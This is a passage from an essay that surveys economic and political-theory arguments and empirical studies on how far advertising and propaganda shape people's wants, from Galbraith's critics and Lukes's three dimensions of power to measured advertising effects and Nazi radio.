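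Even advertising that only informs people can waste resources. *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets* (Creane and Manduchi, 2019) recounts that Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro concluded in 1984 that a few competing firms will do more informative advertising than is good for society. Their analysis assumed that every consumer receives at least one advertisement, and other economists have since produced counter-examples that drop this assumption. The dispute is only about welfare. Buyers in these models know what they want, and firms compete to serve them, even if the firms spend too much on advertising.

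### Stable tastes and changing beliefs

Stigler later went further. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), he and his Chicago colleague Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everybody. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same to all. When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to look for a change in prices or incomes and never to settle for a change in tastes as the explanation. They named Galbraith as the most famous defender of the view they opposed.

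Their proposal relies on a broad meaning of "price". In their theory, households combine the goods they buy with time, skill and knowledge to produce what they ultimately want, such as health, prestige or the enjoyment of music. Each of these has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce a unit of it. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at listening, so an hour of it gives her more enjoyment. The shadow price of that enjoyment falls, and she chooses more of it. Stigler and Becker say that she has acquired a skill, where most people would say she had acquired a taste.

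They treat advertising in the same way. Let x be the quantity of an advertised good, p its price, and A the amount of advertising. The household gets Z = g(A)·x units of what it really wants, so each unit costs p/g(A), and more advertising raises g. Suppose a ring costs $500 and a buyer believes it will bring her 5 units of prestige, at $100 each. After a campaign she believes it will bring her 10, at $50 each. She now buys the ring instead of the coat she would have bought before, although her taste for prestige hasn't changed. On this theory a jeweller competes with anyone else who sells prestige, including the makers of large cars and fashionable clothes.

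As a reply to Galbraith, this argument doesn't show that buyers are better off, because the buyer's belief about the ring may be wrong. Stigler and Becker write that advertising works by leading the household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product, and their algebra is the same whether the campaign was honest or fraudulent. They also doubt that anyone can sort advertisements into informative and persuasive ones by their content, since an honest offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents would be extremely persuasive.

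Stigler and Becker's theory is only slightly better as a defence of influence. In Rothenberg's terms, all advertising on their theory moves the arrow and none of it moves the target. But a seller who controls what a woman believes about every product on the shelf controls what she buys, even though her deepest wants are fixed. Those wants do limit him somewhat, because he has to appeal to something she already cares about, and a rival who offers her a cheaper way to get it may win her over. With wants as general as health or prestige, though, almost any product can claim to serve them.

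Stigler and Becker say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. If a person's behaviour changes when no ordinary price has changed, a defender can always suppose that her skills or beliefs have changed, so no observation could force the defender to admit that her tastes had. The thesis may be a good way to organise research, but it does not show that Galbraith was wrong about advertisers.

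### Judging by the tastes before or after

If advertising changes tastes, an economist who wants to know whether a campaign made people better off has to choose between the tastes they had before it and the tastes they had afterwards. Dorothea Braithwaite used the earlier tastes in a 1928 paper. By that standard, advertising gets people to buy extra units that are worth less to them than they pay, and she showed that a monopolist's advertising can then benefit buyers only if the price falls. An advertiser could reply that his customers now like the product more, and that no one is entitled to favor their old tastes over their new ones.

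In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) found that in a wide range of cases markets produce too much advertising that changes tastes, whether one judges by the tastes people had before the advertising or by those they have afterwards. This holds even when the firm's profits count as part of society's gain. They first showed this for a monopoly, and the result became stronger when they allowed for competing firms.

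To illustrate the reasoning, again with invented numbers, suppose a monopolist sells 1,000 units at $10 each. Each unit costs $6 to make, so the firm's profit is $4,000. An $800 campaign lets it raise the price to $11 and sell 1,050 units. Its profit is now 1,050 × $5 − $800 = $4,450, a gain of $450.

But $1,000 of the firm's new revenue comes from charging the original buyers a dollar more for units they were already buying. That money has only moved from their pockets to the firm's. What society has gained is 50 extra units. By the new tastes, each of these is worth at least $11 to its buyer, or $5 more than it cost to make, which comes to about $250 in all. By the old tastes each is worth less than $10, which makes less than $200. The campaign used up $800, so society loses about $550 by the new standard and a little over $600 by the old one. For small campaigns the general rule is

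change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price)

and in this case it gives $450 − $1,000 = −$550.

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that Dixit and Norman apply the same tastes before and after the campaign, so they never count any additional enjoyment that the original 1,000 buyers get from their units. If the campaign makes each of those units worth $1.20 more to its buyer, that adds $1,200, and the loss of $550 becomes a gain of $650. Whether to count this depends on what one thinks the buyers received. Someone who enjoys a watch more because other people now admire it has arguably gained something real. But if people merely rate the same drink more highly than before, it is hard to see how to compare the two ratings, and Galbraith would say that the campaign had raised their standards along with their satisfaction.

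Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, found a problem that doesn't depend on this question. He argued that Dixit and Norman's reasoning requires that the units were already going, before the campaign, to the people who would value them most, judged by their tastes after it. With more than one consumer, that will not generally be true. A campaign may win over somebody who had never bought the product but who now values it more than some existing customers do. If she gets a unit that one of them would otherwise have bought, that is a gain Dixit and Norman don't count.

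Their result for monopoly also applies only to advertising that raises the price, and Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising usually does. In the Butters model, advertising doesn't change the price if each unit costs the same to make. The monopolist then advertises too little, because buyers keep part of the benefit of hearing about the product. So there is no general answer to whether markets produce too much advertising.

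None of these economists was trying to show that consumers are in charge. Dixit and Norman assume that sellers change people's tastes, then ask whether the result is worth the expense. Even if we accepted Fisher and McGowan's objection in full and concluded that people are delighted with how advertising has changed them, we would not have shown that they had any say in it.

### Advertisements as goods

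Becker returned to the subject with another Chicago economist, Kevin Murphy. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) avoids the choice between old and new tastes by including advertisements in a single set of fixed preferences. A person's satisfaction is U(A, X, Y), where A is the advertising for a product, X is how much of the product she has, and Y is everything else. Advertising complements the product, meaning that an additional unit of X is worth more to her when A is higher. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compares this to films and popcorn. Going to a film makes people want popcorn, but nobody concludes that the film has changed their tastes.

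He and Becker think this also explains why car buyers pay more attention to advertisements for a model after they have bought it. If the advertisement makes the car more enjoyable, the car should make the advertisement more enjoyable too.

An advertisement can be a complement to a product whether or not people like the advertisement itself. Becker and Murphy call it a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if someone would have to pay them to see it. They think radio and television advertisements are mostly bads, which broadcasters make up for with programmes people enjoy. They say many advertisements raise demand by making people anxious, envious or guilty. Their theory therefore doesn't imply that advertising is good for people, and they conclude that there may be too much or too little of it, depending on the circumstances.

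Economists outside Chicago noticed that the theory concedes a lot. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that commentators tend to discuss shoes that make the buyer feel like a basketball star, but an advertisement counts equally well as a complement if it makes people dissatisfied with the shoes they have. He says that by Becker and Murphy's own test, most of what we think of as advertising is a bad.

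Their theory allows for Galbraith's worst case. Suppose that to buy a skin cream, a woman must give up 4 units of satisfaction from other things. Before she sees any advertising, the cream is worth 3 to her, so she doesn't buy it. An advertisement then makes her feel worse about her skin, which lowers her satisfaction by 2, and raises the value of the cream to 6. She buys it, and she is right to, since otherwise she would be left at −2. With the cream she is at −2 + 6 − 4 = 0, where she began. The producer has sold a jar and she has gained nothing, as Galbraith said might happen to a whole society. If the advertisement had lowered her satisfaction by 5, she would still have bought the cream and ended at −3.

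Becker and Murphy would add that she chose to watch the programme in which the advertisement appeared, and that the programme may have been worth more to her than she lost from the advertisement. This is a fair point about television and a partial defence of advertising on welfare grounds. But as Bagwell notes, it doesn't apply to a poster on the side of a bus, because nobody compensates the people who have to look at it.

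Their theory gives even less support to the idea that she has influence. If her preferences are fixed, she responds to each possible campaign in a settled way, and a seller who knows this can choose the campaign that gets the response he wants. He decides how much advertising there will be and what it will make her feel before she decides whether to buy the cream. She does control whether she watches. Broadcasters have to put on something she likes if they want her to sit through the commercials, so she has real influence over the programmes.

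## Propaganda, false needs and power over what people want

Voters who act on a false story about a distant country may never learn that it was false, whereas people who buy a bad shampoo find out the first time they use it. Critics of propaganda therefore have a stronger starting point than Galbraith had. Their case bears on the political and cultural parts of Kulveit and colleagues' claim, because votes and shared beliefs can hardly keep a state in line with what people want if someone else has supplied the beliefs.

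### The manufacture of consent

The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* recounts how the British government and press worked together during the First World War to build support for the fighting with invented stories, including one about German "corpse factories". Soon after the war, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *Public Opinion*, traced the public's weakness to a mistake in democratic theory. Early American democrats never had to ask where citizens got their information, because they pictured a rural township where everybody knew everybody else and could see the facts for themselves. Citizens of a large country have to judge wars and treaties that they never see. They rely on mental pictures from parents, teachers and newspapers, which their own experience does little to correct.

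Whoever supplies voters' pictures of the world can therefore influence what they want. Lippmann called this the manufacture of consent, and he thought psychology and modern communications had made it much more effective. Under the impact of propaganda, he wrote, "the old constants of our thinking have become variables". Democratic theory starts from voters' opinions, and Lippmann argued that propaganda could now change them.

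One of Lippmann's examples suggests that people can keep their influence even when others shape their beliefs. He argues that the men who wrote the US Constitution openly meant to limit popular rule. Thomas Jefferson taught Americans to read the same document as an instrument of democracy, which Lippmann calls a fiction. But people who believed the fiction began to find it undemocratic that a few gentlemen should hold public office for life, and Andrew Jackson later gave the offices to his party's supporters, on the principle that an ordinary man was fit for any of them. Lippmann adds that this created a new governing class. He also says that the original plan offended the moral feeling of the age, so in Rothenberg's terms Jefferson moved the arrow at least as much as the target.

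Edward Bernays, a New York publicist, accepted a similar diagnosis. Bernays (1928) opens *Propaganda* by saying that the people who deliberately manipulate the public's habits and opinions form an "invisible government". He was defending their work. Bernays argues that huge numbers of people have to cooperate if society is to run smoothly, and they can't each investigate everything, so they let others narrow their choices. A shopper who ran chemical tests on every soap before choosing one would never finish her shopping, and voters face the same difficulty with public questions.

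Bernays's best example is selling pianos. An old-fashioned salesman would ask people to buy one, but Bernays would get the public to accept the idea that a home should have a music room. A man who has set aside a corner of his parlour for music will then think of buying a piano, and the thought "will come to him as his own idea". If the method works, the buyer can honestly report that nobody persuaded him, so a researcher who asks him where his want came from will not learn about the campaign.

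But Bernays was selling this service and had reason to exaggerate its effects. The introduction to a later edition of his book calls his picture of careful experts managing a pliable public a myth. Bernays himself admitted that a campaign usually faces an opposing campaign, each trying to win the majority. Hayek later made a similar point about rival producers.

Lippmann worried that a few people could get what they wanted through everyone else's choices, and Bernays offered his clients a way to do so. Neither implies that the public's choices have no effect, since nobody would pay to shape votes and purchases that made no difference.

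### Five filters and no planner

Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, took Lippmann's phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). They wanted to explain how a press that no government censors could still produce something close to propaganda without anyone organising it. In the United States, they argue, news has to pass through five filters:

1. Rich people and large profit-seeking companies own the main news outlets.
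2. The outlets get most of their income from advertisers, not from readers or viewers.
3. Reporters need a steady, cheap supply of news that sounds credible, so they rely on officials, companies and the experts whom both of these fund.
4. Powerful groups can make a story expensive by complaining, suing or organising pressure, which Herman and Chomsky call flak.
5. During the Cold War, hostility to communism gave journalists a standard way to divide the world into friends and enemies.

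The advertising filter shows most clearly how this could work without a planner. Herman and Chomsky describe the *Daily Herald*, a working-class British newspaper that had far more readers than *The Times* but failed in the 1960s. Its readers had little money to spend, so advertisers paid much less to reach them. The readers kept buying the paper, but what they paid mattered less than the money of companies seeking richer customers. No advertiser needed to dislike the paper's politics for it to fail.

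Herman and Chomsky's argument therefore avoids Hayek's reply to Galbraith, because owners, advertisers and officials don't need to coordinate if their pressures mostly push the news the same way. Herman and Chomsky still expect the press to report disagreements among powerful people, but to exclude views that have no powerful supporters.

Herman and Chomsky's main evidence in *Manufacturing Consent* compares how the press covered similar events. They found that American news outlets gave more coverage to one priest murdered by police in Communist Poland in 1984 than to a hundred religious figures killed in Latin American countries friendly to the United States. Some of that gap may have ordinary causes, such as the trial of the priest's killers, which gave reporters something to write about. Herman later stressed that their model describes how the media behave and does not assume that audiences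 believe what they read, so how far propaganda changes minds has to be measured separately.

Even if the model is entirely right, human choices still matter, because owners and advertisers make choices too, and theirs outweigh the readers'.

### False needs

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse makes a much more sweeping claim in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He calls a need false when particular social interests impose it on a person in order to repress him, and when it perpetuates toil, aggressiveness, misery or injustice. In his view, false needs include most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying them may be very pleasant, but Marcuse calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness", because it keeps people from noticing what is wrong with their society and changing it.

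This definition covers both where a need comes from and what it does, and the second part matters more. Marcuse says that society has always conditioned human needs beyond the biological level, and that people who replace false needs with true ones replace one kind of preconditioning with another. So Hayek's example of novels, which shows that a learned taste can be valuable, is no objection to him. Marcuse judges needs by how well they serve the development of everyone, given the resources a society has. Food, clothing and housing come first, followed by the reduction of toil and poverty. By this test, a man who works overtime all year to pay for a second car has a false need if the same economy could have given everybody a decent home and a shorter week.

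Marcuse answers the objection that he overrates the media by arguing that people had been conditioned long before they bought a television, and that goods themselves carry attitudes and habits. When a worker watches the same programmes as his boss, and a typist is as well made up as her employer's daughter, he concludes that they now share the needs that preserve the existing order. He also thinks that people have lost most of the private space in which they could once judge and resist the demands they absorbed from society, and that they now identify with it immediately. He argues that people can still vote and shop without being free, because "free election of masters does not abolish the masters or the slaves."

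Marcuse concedes that advanced industrial society offers a good way of life, much better than before. Its economy would count as well aligned by Kulveit and colleagues' definition, but Marcuse sees people's satisfaction as part of the problem. In *One-dimensional Society*, he writes that the ability to contain social change is perhaps this society's most singular achievement.

Marcuse says that individuals must decide for themselves which needs are false, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free from manipulation and can give their own answer. He also denies that any tribunal may decide for them. This leaves nobody able to judge, yet Marcuse himself classes most of the ways people relax as false needs. He could reply that he is only offering an argument, which readers may reject. But if people have lost as much of their inner independence as he says, it is hard to see who could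 weigh the argument. He asks how people who have been dominated so effectively can create the conditions of their own freedom, and offers no clear answer. The student protesters who read him in the later 1960s evidently still had some capacity to object.

### Three ways of having power

Steven Lukes, a British political and social theorist, put the idea in a form researchers could try to apply. His 1974 essay answered American political scientists who had studied power by watching who won public arguments. Lukes argued that powerful people can win open conflicts, keep issues off the agenda, or shape what others want so that no conflict arises. He called these the three dimensions of power. *Power* (Lukes, 2005) reprints the essay with new chapters that defend it and correct some of it.

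His main example comes from Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962.

The political scientist Robert Dahl studied who held power in New Haven by recording whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. He found different winners in each field. In Gary this method would reveal very little about US Steel, because the company seldom took part in the town's deliberations. The record would show that campaigners wanted a law and eventually got one.

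Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers should also look for grievances that never come up for a decision. Gary's campaigners against air pollution had such a grievance. One of them said company executives would agree that the pollution was terrible, pat the campaigners on the head, and do nothing. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. Crenson concludes that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from emerging. The campaigners still wanted clean air, but nobody had to vote on it.

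Suppose that another resident has breathed the smoke since childhood and thinks that air is like this in any town with jobs. He has no complaint, so neither method would detect any power over him. Lukes thinks this kind of power may be the most effective, because people who see no alternative to their situation, or think it natural, will not resist it. Crenson's evidence only partly supports the idea that Gary had many such residents. He argues that local institutions influence what people choose to care about, but his study mostly concerns a demand that politicians did not take up.

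All of this could have happened without anyone at US Steel intending it. Lukes allows that groups and institutions can exercise power, including by inaction or without realising it. In his view, a drug company that unknowingly poisons people has power over them if its managers could have found out that the drug was dangerous. But cigarette companies did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

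### Who says what people really want

If a resident reports no grievance about smoke, someone else has to say that it is against his interests. Nelson Polsby, a colleague of Dahl's, objected that an analyst who assigns people "real" interests can accuse them of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him, so nothing they say could prove him wrong. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, an observer can't tell whether someone has exercised power over them or the theory is mistaken.

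Lukes answered in 1974 that people's real interests are what they would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of the power in question, for instance through democratic participation. The resident, rather than the company or the professor, would therefore decide what his interests are. Since he doesn't have that autonomy now, Lukes looks for indirect evidence of what the resident would choose. One source is a comparison with similar people elsewhere, such as those in East Chicago. Another is how people behave when power over them weakens or when they see a way out. Lukes points to the Czechs in 1968, when their government relaxed its controls, and to India's Untouchables, many of whom converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism because these religions proclaimed equality. He admits that such evidence can never be conclusive.

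The conversions are good evidence that many people at the bottom of the caste system did not want to be there, but weaker evidence that power had shaped their wants, because people who had always hated their position and were waiting for a chance to leave would also have converted. The political scientist James Scott thinks this is what usually happens. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argues that slaves, serfs and untouchables flattered their masters in public and mocked them in private. If Scott is right, the powerful have blocked people's wants without changing them. Lukes replies that Scott draws mainly on societies ruled by open coercion, and that the same person can defy one part of an arrangement and accept another.

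Critics also attacked the idea of relative autonomy. Ted Benton asked how anyone would know when enough of a company's power was gone, and whether some third party might be influencing the resident instead. He added that someone raised in a very different society might not be the same person, so it would be odd to treat that person's preferences as the resident's. The observer is also still deciding for the resident by choosing the conditions under which his answer counts.

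By 2005 Lukes had changed several of his views. He had defined power as affecting people against their interests, but he now calls this domination and treats it as only one kind of power. He also says that power is an ability its holder may never need to use, and that a person can have it by serving other people's interests. He had written as if each person had a single set of interests, but he now accepts that a person has many interests and that these conflict. The resident of Gary wants healthy lungs and a job. If pollution controls would drive the steelworks elsewhere, Lukes now suggests, the resident's best interest is to have both, which would require controls throughout the United States so that no town suffered for acting alone.

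Lukes also gives up the idea that there is one correct list of real interests. He now thinks that what counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain and on the framework she uses, and that she has to justify both. This meets some of Benton's criticism, but it also means that two careful researchers could disagree about whether anyone dominates the same contented resident, and no observation would settle it. In Lukes's defence, any claim that power has misled people needs a standpoint outside their present beliefs. He now takes "false consciousness" to mean that others have misled people, and he denies that saying so implies privileged access to the truth.

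Polsby's charge that the theory cannot be tested is partly right. Whether smoke is bad for the resident, all things considered, is partly a value judgment, but whether the company's dominance made him less concerned about smoke is a factual question. Researchers could investigate it by asking residents about dirty air in equally polluted towns with and without a dominant firm. If residents were equally concerned in both kinds of town, the claim about Gary would fail. Crenson compared 51 cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. But he relied on interviews with political leaders, so his results bear more on which issues reach politics than on what ordinary people want.

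Anyone who asks whether human choices drive society needs only the factual half. If US Steel caused the resident's indifference, then his vote passes on the company's influence, whether or not he would be better off with cleaner air. The puzzle about real interests is serious for a theory of domination, but researchers can find out who influences whom without solving it.

### Overridden or irrelevant

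Marcuse comes closest to implying that human inputs count for nothing. He sometimes blames "vested interests" for manipulating needs, which would mean that some people are still getting their way. Elsewhere he says that the productive apparatus imposes its own requirements on work, leisure and culture. If it has shaped the managers' wants along with everyone else's, then no one is directing it according to wants formed independently of it. Even then, it would still need people's work and money, just as a coffee chain that could make its customers crave chicory would still need them to buy it.

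Lukes rejects the idea that power over people's wants could be total. He thinks it always concerns particular areas of life and is never more than partly effective outside fiction. He also thinks people can consent to someone's power and still resent how that person uses it. On this view, the resident of Gary may accept the smoke and still vote against the company's candidate over wages.

Lukes's best historical example comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that men wanted women to be willing slaves and had used the whole of women's education to make them so. If Mill is right, men's wishes partly shaped Victorian women's choices, and the resulting society still followed human wishes, though mostly those of men. Mill also observed that more and more women were protesting, so this education had not worked on all of them.

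Lippmann, Bernays, and Herman and Chomsky likewise describe some people overriding others. Their accounts are a serious objection to the claim that society follows the wishes of people in general. They do not support the further claim that people have no control to lose, because publicists, owners and officials are also people, and the readers and voters they influence keep some ability to refuse.

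## How far advertising and propaganda have changed what people want

Researchers have measured the effects of persuasion on shoppers, voters and schoolchildren, and their results range from no detectable effect to attitudes that people still held sixty years later. The objection's first premise, that the economy, the media and the state form people's preferences, therefore looks weak or strong depending on which studies one reads.

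A company's sales figures do not show whether its advertising made people spend more overall or only took customers from a rival. Galbraith's claim is mostly about how much people spend and on what kinds of things, and a shopper who only changes brands has still decided both for herself.

### Television advertising and the sales of a brand

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 established brands in American grocery stores, drugstores and similar shops between 2010 and 2014. It used each brand's weekly sales in thousands of stores and the amount of its advertising that people in each area saw. Companies advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so advertising and sales would rise together even if the advertisements had no effect.

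To get round this, Shapiro and his co-authors relied on the way stations sell advertising time. Companies buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and later buyers take whatever slots are left. People in one city can therefore see an advertisement more often in a given week than people in another, for reasons unrelated to what they want to buy. The researchers compared each store with itself at other times, allowed for the season and for nationwide changes from month to month, and treated the remaining differences in advertising as more or less accidental.

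For the median brand, 10% more advertising brings about 0.14% more sales in the long run (an elasticity of 0.014), including later purchases by people who remember the advertisement. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Shoppers responded far more strongly to price. A 1% price cut went with about 1.6% more sales for the median brand.

Shapiro and colleagues found an average advertising elasticity of 0.023, much smaller than most earlier estimates. Reviews that average the published estimates put the long-run elasticity above 0.15, but companies and journals may prefer to report campaigns that worked. A better comparison is a set of 1980s experiments, summarised by Leonard Lodish and colleagues in 1995, in which researchers showed different advertisements to different households on the same cable system. The average elasticity for established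 products in those experiments was 0.05, still more than twice what Shapiro and colleagues found.

By a rough calculation, a brand with the median sales in the sample, $341 million a year, and the median television budget, $10.5 million, would lose about $900,000 by advertising 10% more. The extra advertising would cost $1.05 million and raise sales by 0.14%, or about $480,000. If the brand kept 30 cents of each extra dollar, it would earn only about $143,000. Shapiro and his co-authors estimate that more than 80% of the brands lose money on their advertising in a typical week, and that only about a third do better with their whole schedule than they would with no television advertising. The second estimate is less certain because few of these brands ever stop advertising.

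The large sums firms spend on advertising, which Galbraith cited, are poor evidence that it works. Shapiro and his co-authors suggest that managers may wrongly believe in their campaigns, or may fear for their careers if somebody shows the campaigns were a waste. Soft-drink makers would be unlikely to lose money on advertising if they could make people want whatever they had in stock.

The same researchers also estimated that, on average, a brand's sales do not change when its main competitor advertises more. About 10% of brands lost sales and about 10% gained them, perhaps because the rival's advertisements reminded people that the product existed. By contrast, Lambin's earlier European study found that rivals' advertising lowered a brand's sales.

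All 288 brands in the study, which included shampoos and soft drinks, were already well known, so it cannot test Galbraith's view that new products most need someone to arouse interest in them. It also leaves out cars, holidays and clothes, where he might have expected emulation to matter more.

### Why small effects are hard to see

An effect that a researcher cannot distinguish from zero may still be worth a great deal to an advertiser. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, economists who had worked at Yahoo, showed this with 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial companies spent $2.8 million on online advertising. They first described the results in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), then published them as *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). Each experiment randomly determined who could see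 the advertisements, and most of the campaigns reached at least hundreds of thousands of people.

The effect of advertising on sales is hard to measure because companies spend very little on advertising per person, while people's purchases vary widely for other reasons. In a typical campaign, the company spent 14 cents on each customer. With a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of sales, it needed to sell an average of 35 cents' worth of extra goods per customer to earn a 25% return. But the average customer spent $7 during the campaign, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much customers differ, was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few made large purchases.

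The usual way to judge such an experiment is to divide the difference between the two groups by its margin of error. For two groups of N people each, the expected result is

t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

Researchers look for a t-statistic of at least about 1.65 before they conclude that a campaign had an effect. For a campaign earning a 25% return, t is about 1.04 with 100,000 people in each group, so the experiment would usually miss the effect. With a million in each group, t is about 3.3, which is enough to show that the advertisements had some effect. Measuring how profitable they were takes far more people. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably have distinguished a 50% return from breaking even, and none could have distinguished a 10% return.

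Studies without random assignment face a worse problem, because companies aim their advertisements at people who are already likely to buy. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, which sells data to advertisers, who wrote in 2008 that one could measure the effect of an online advertisement simply by comparing people who had seen it with people who had not. He reported a 300% improvement by this method. Lewis and Rao point out that if this were right, advertisements should cost at least ten times as much as they do.

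When Shapiro and colleagues limited their study of television advertising to brands for which they had at least an even chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05, the estimates moved closer to zero, with a median of 0.0085. Weak data therefore do not explain why they found so few large effects, though many brands may have effects too small to detect.

Small effects could still add up. Lewis and Rao calculate that American advertising as a whole must bring in roughly $3,500 to $5,500 of extra sales per household each year to pay for itself. Households could supply all of this by switching brands, without spending more in total, because each company would count sales taken from competitors as extra.

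### Whether advertising raises total spending

In the United States, advertising and consumer spending have tended to rise and fall together, and economists have long disagreed about which drives which. Lester Taylor and Daniel Weiserbs concluded in 1972 that advertising raises total consumption. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, replied that the yearly figures Taylor and Weiserbs used were too coarse to show whether advertising or consumption changed first. Consumers respond to advertising mostly within a year, and firms adjust their advertising to sales almost as fast.

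"Advertising and Aggregate Consumption" (1980), by Richard Ashley, Clive Granger and Richard Schmalensee, used quarterly American figures for 1956 to 1975 and a test that Granger had devised. In Granger's sense, one series causes another if adding its past values improves forecasts based on the other's own past. The three economists built their forecasting models on the first fifteen years and tested them on the last five. Knowing past advertising reduced the average squared error in forecasts of consumer spending by only about 5%, which was not statistically significant. Knowing past spending reduced the error in forecasts of advertising by 26%. They call the second result "hardly overwhelming", since chance would produce it nearly one time in ten, but it fits the common practice of setting the advertising budget as a share of sales.

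The test does not fully rule out an effect of advertising on spending. The two moved together within the same quarter, and quarterly figures can't show which moved first. Ashley and his co-authors thought it implausible that advertising would work within weeks and then have no lasting effect, though an advertisement that persuades people to buy a fridge this month instead of next year would do something like that.

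Later studies have not settled the matter. Marattin (2008), in *The Impact of Advertising on Aggregate Consumption*, used quarterly Italian figures for 1980 to 2000 and found that the elasticity of consumption with respect to advertising was 0.034 in the short term and 0.16 in the long term. The long-term figure is more than ten times the median American brand's elasticity for its own television advertising. This is odd because a brand's figure includes customers won from rivals, which don't add to a country's total consumption. Part of the Italian figure may reflect firms advertising more when people spend more.

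Molinari and Turino (2018), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, built a model of the whole American economy and fitted it to quarterly figures for 1976 to 2006. Households in their model get satisfaction only from what they consume above a certain threshold, and advertising raises the threshold. A firm's advertisements raise it for its own product. Advertisements for other products lower it, to a degree that depends on a number γ between 0 and 1. If all firms are alike, the threshold for each product is

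(1 − γ) × (the effect of a firm's own advertising)

When γ is 1, advertisements only move customers between firms and cancel out overall, as Hayek expected of rival producers. When γ is 0, every advertisement adds to the total that people want. Molinari and Turino estimate γ at 0.593, with a 90% interval from 0.354 to 0.822. So if a firm's own campaign raised its threshold by 10 units, everyone else's campaigns would lower it by about 6, leaving a net rise of about 4. A household that bought 100 units would then get the satisfaction that about 96 would have given without advertising.

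People who feel short of things work more to buy them. In Molinari and Turino's fitted model, advertising raises long-run consumption by 6.79% and hours worked by 11% relative to the same economy without advertising, and wages fall by about 2.5% because more people want work. Households end up worse off, by the equivalent of about 5% of their consumption if judged by the tastes they would have had without advertising, or about 1% if judged by the tastes advertising has given them. Molinari and Turino note that this is close to what Galbraith suggested about a worker who always needs more.

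The model puts a number on his suggestion but is not a strong test of it, because Molinari and Turino assume that advertising makes people dissatisfied with what they have. The data only help to determine how far rival campaigns cancel each other out. If γ is set to 1, long-run consumption falls by about 1.6%, because advertising then just uses up labour. The intervals are also very wide, and the one for consumption runs from 0.42% to 17.3%.

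They also do not measure the strength of advertising directly, but choose the strength at which sensible firms would spend as much on it as American firms do, about 3% of GDP. But Shapiro and colleagues found that most brands advertise well beyond the point where it pays. If firms in general make this mistake, advertising is much weaker than this method implies, and the 6.79% is too high.

If the estimate is right, advertising accounts for around a fifteenth of what Americans buy. That is modest compared with the claim that producers create the wants they satisfy. Advertising could still influence much of the rest by steering people from one kind of product to another, which a total for the whole economy would not show.

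### Political campaigns with an opponent

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analyzed 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some voters, chosen at random, and left others alone. Other researchers had run 40 of the experiments, and Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine, which greatly increased the evidence about calls and visits. In both sets, their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

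The researchers found that campaigns persuaded some voters in only two situations. In the first, a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify the voters who would mind. In the second, the campaign contacted voters long before election day and the researchers measured the effect immediately, but this effect wore off. Otherwise campaigns had little effect, presumably because voters knew each candidate's party and needed to know little else.

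A later experiment suggests that online political advertising is no more powerful. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users, some of whom had political advertisements removed from their feeds for the last six weeks before the vote. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew about politics, how they rated the candidates or whether they voted. Much of the advertising went to people who already supported the party that had paid for it.

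These experiments measure how slightly more or less persuasion affects people who have been hearing from both parties for years. They don't show how people became Democrats or Republicans, or why those are the two choices.

### When one side has the microphone

Control of German radio changed in the early 1930s while people kept the same sets, which makes it an unusually good test of propaganda. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with good and poor radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the radio, and good reception helped them in the campaign for the March election.

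Later, Nazi radio helped the party to recruit members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. It was most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. In places with little such history, anti-Semitic acts became less common, which suggests that the broadcasts put people off. Adena and her co-authors measured votes, membership and denunciations, so their figures do not separate listeners who joined the party to keep their jobs from those the broadcasts converted. But fear and ambition are less likely to explain the differences between towns with good and bad reception, since the party was powerful in both.

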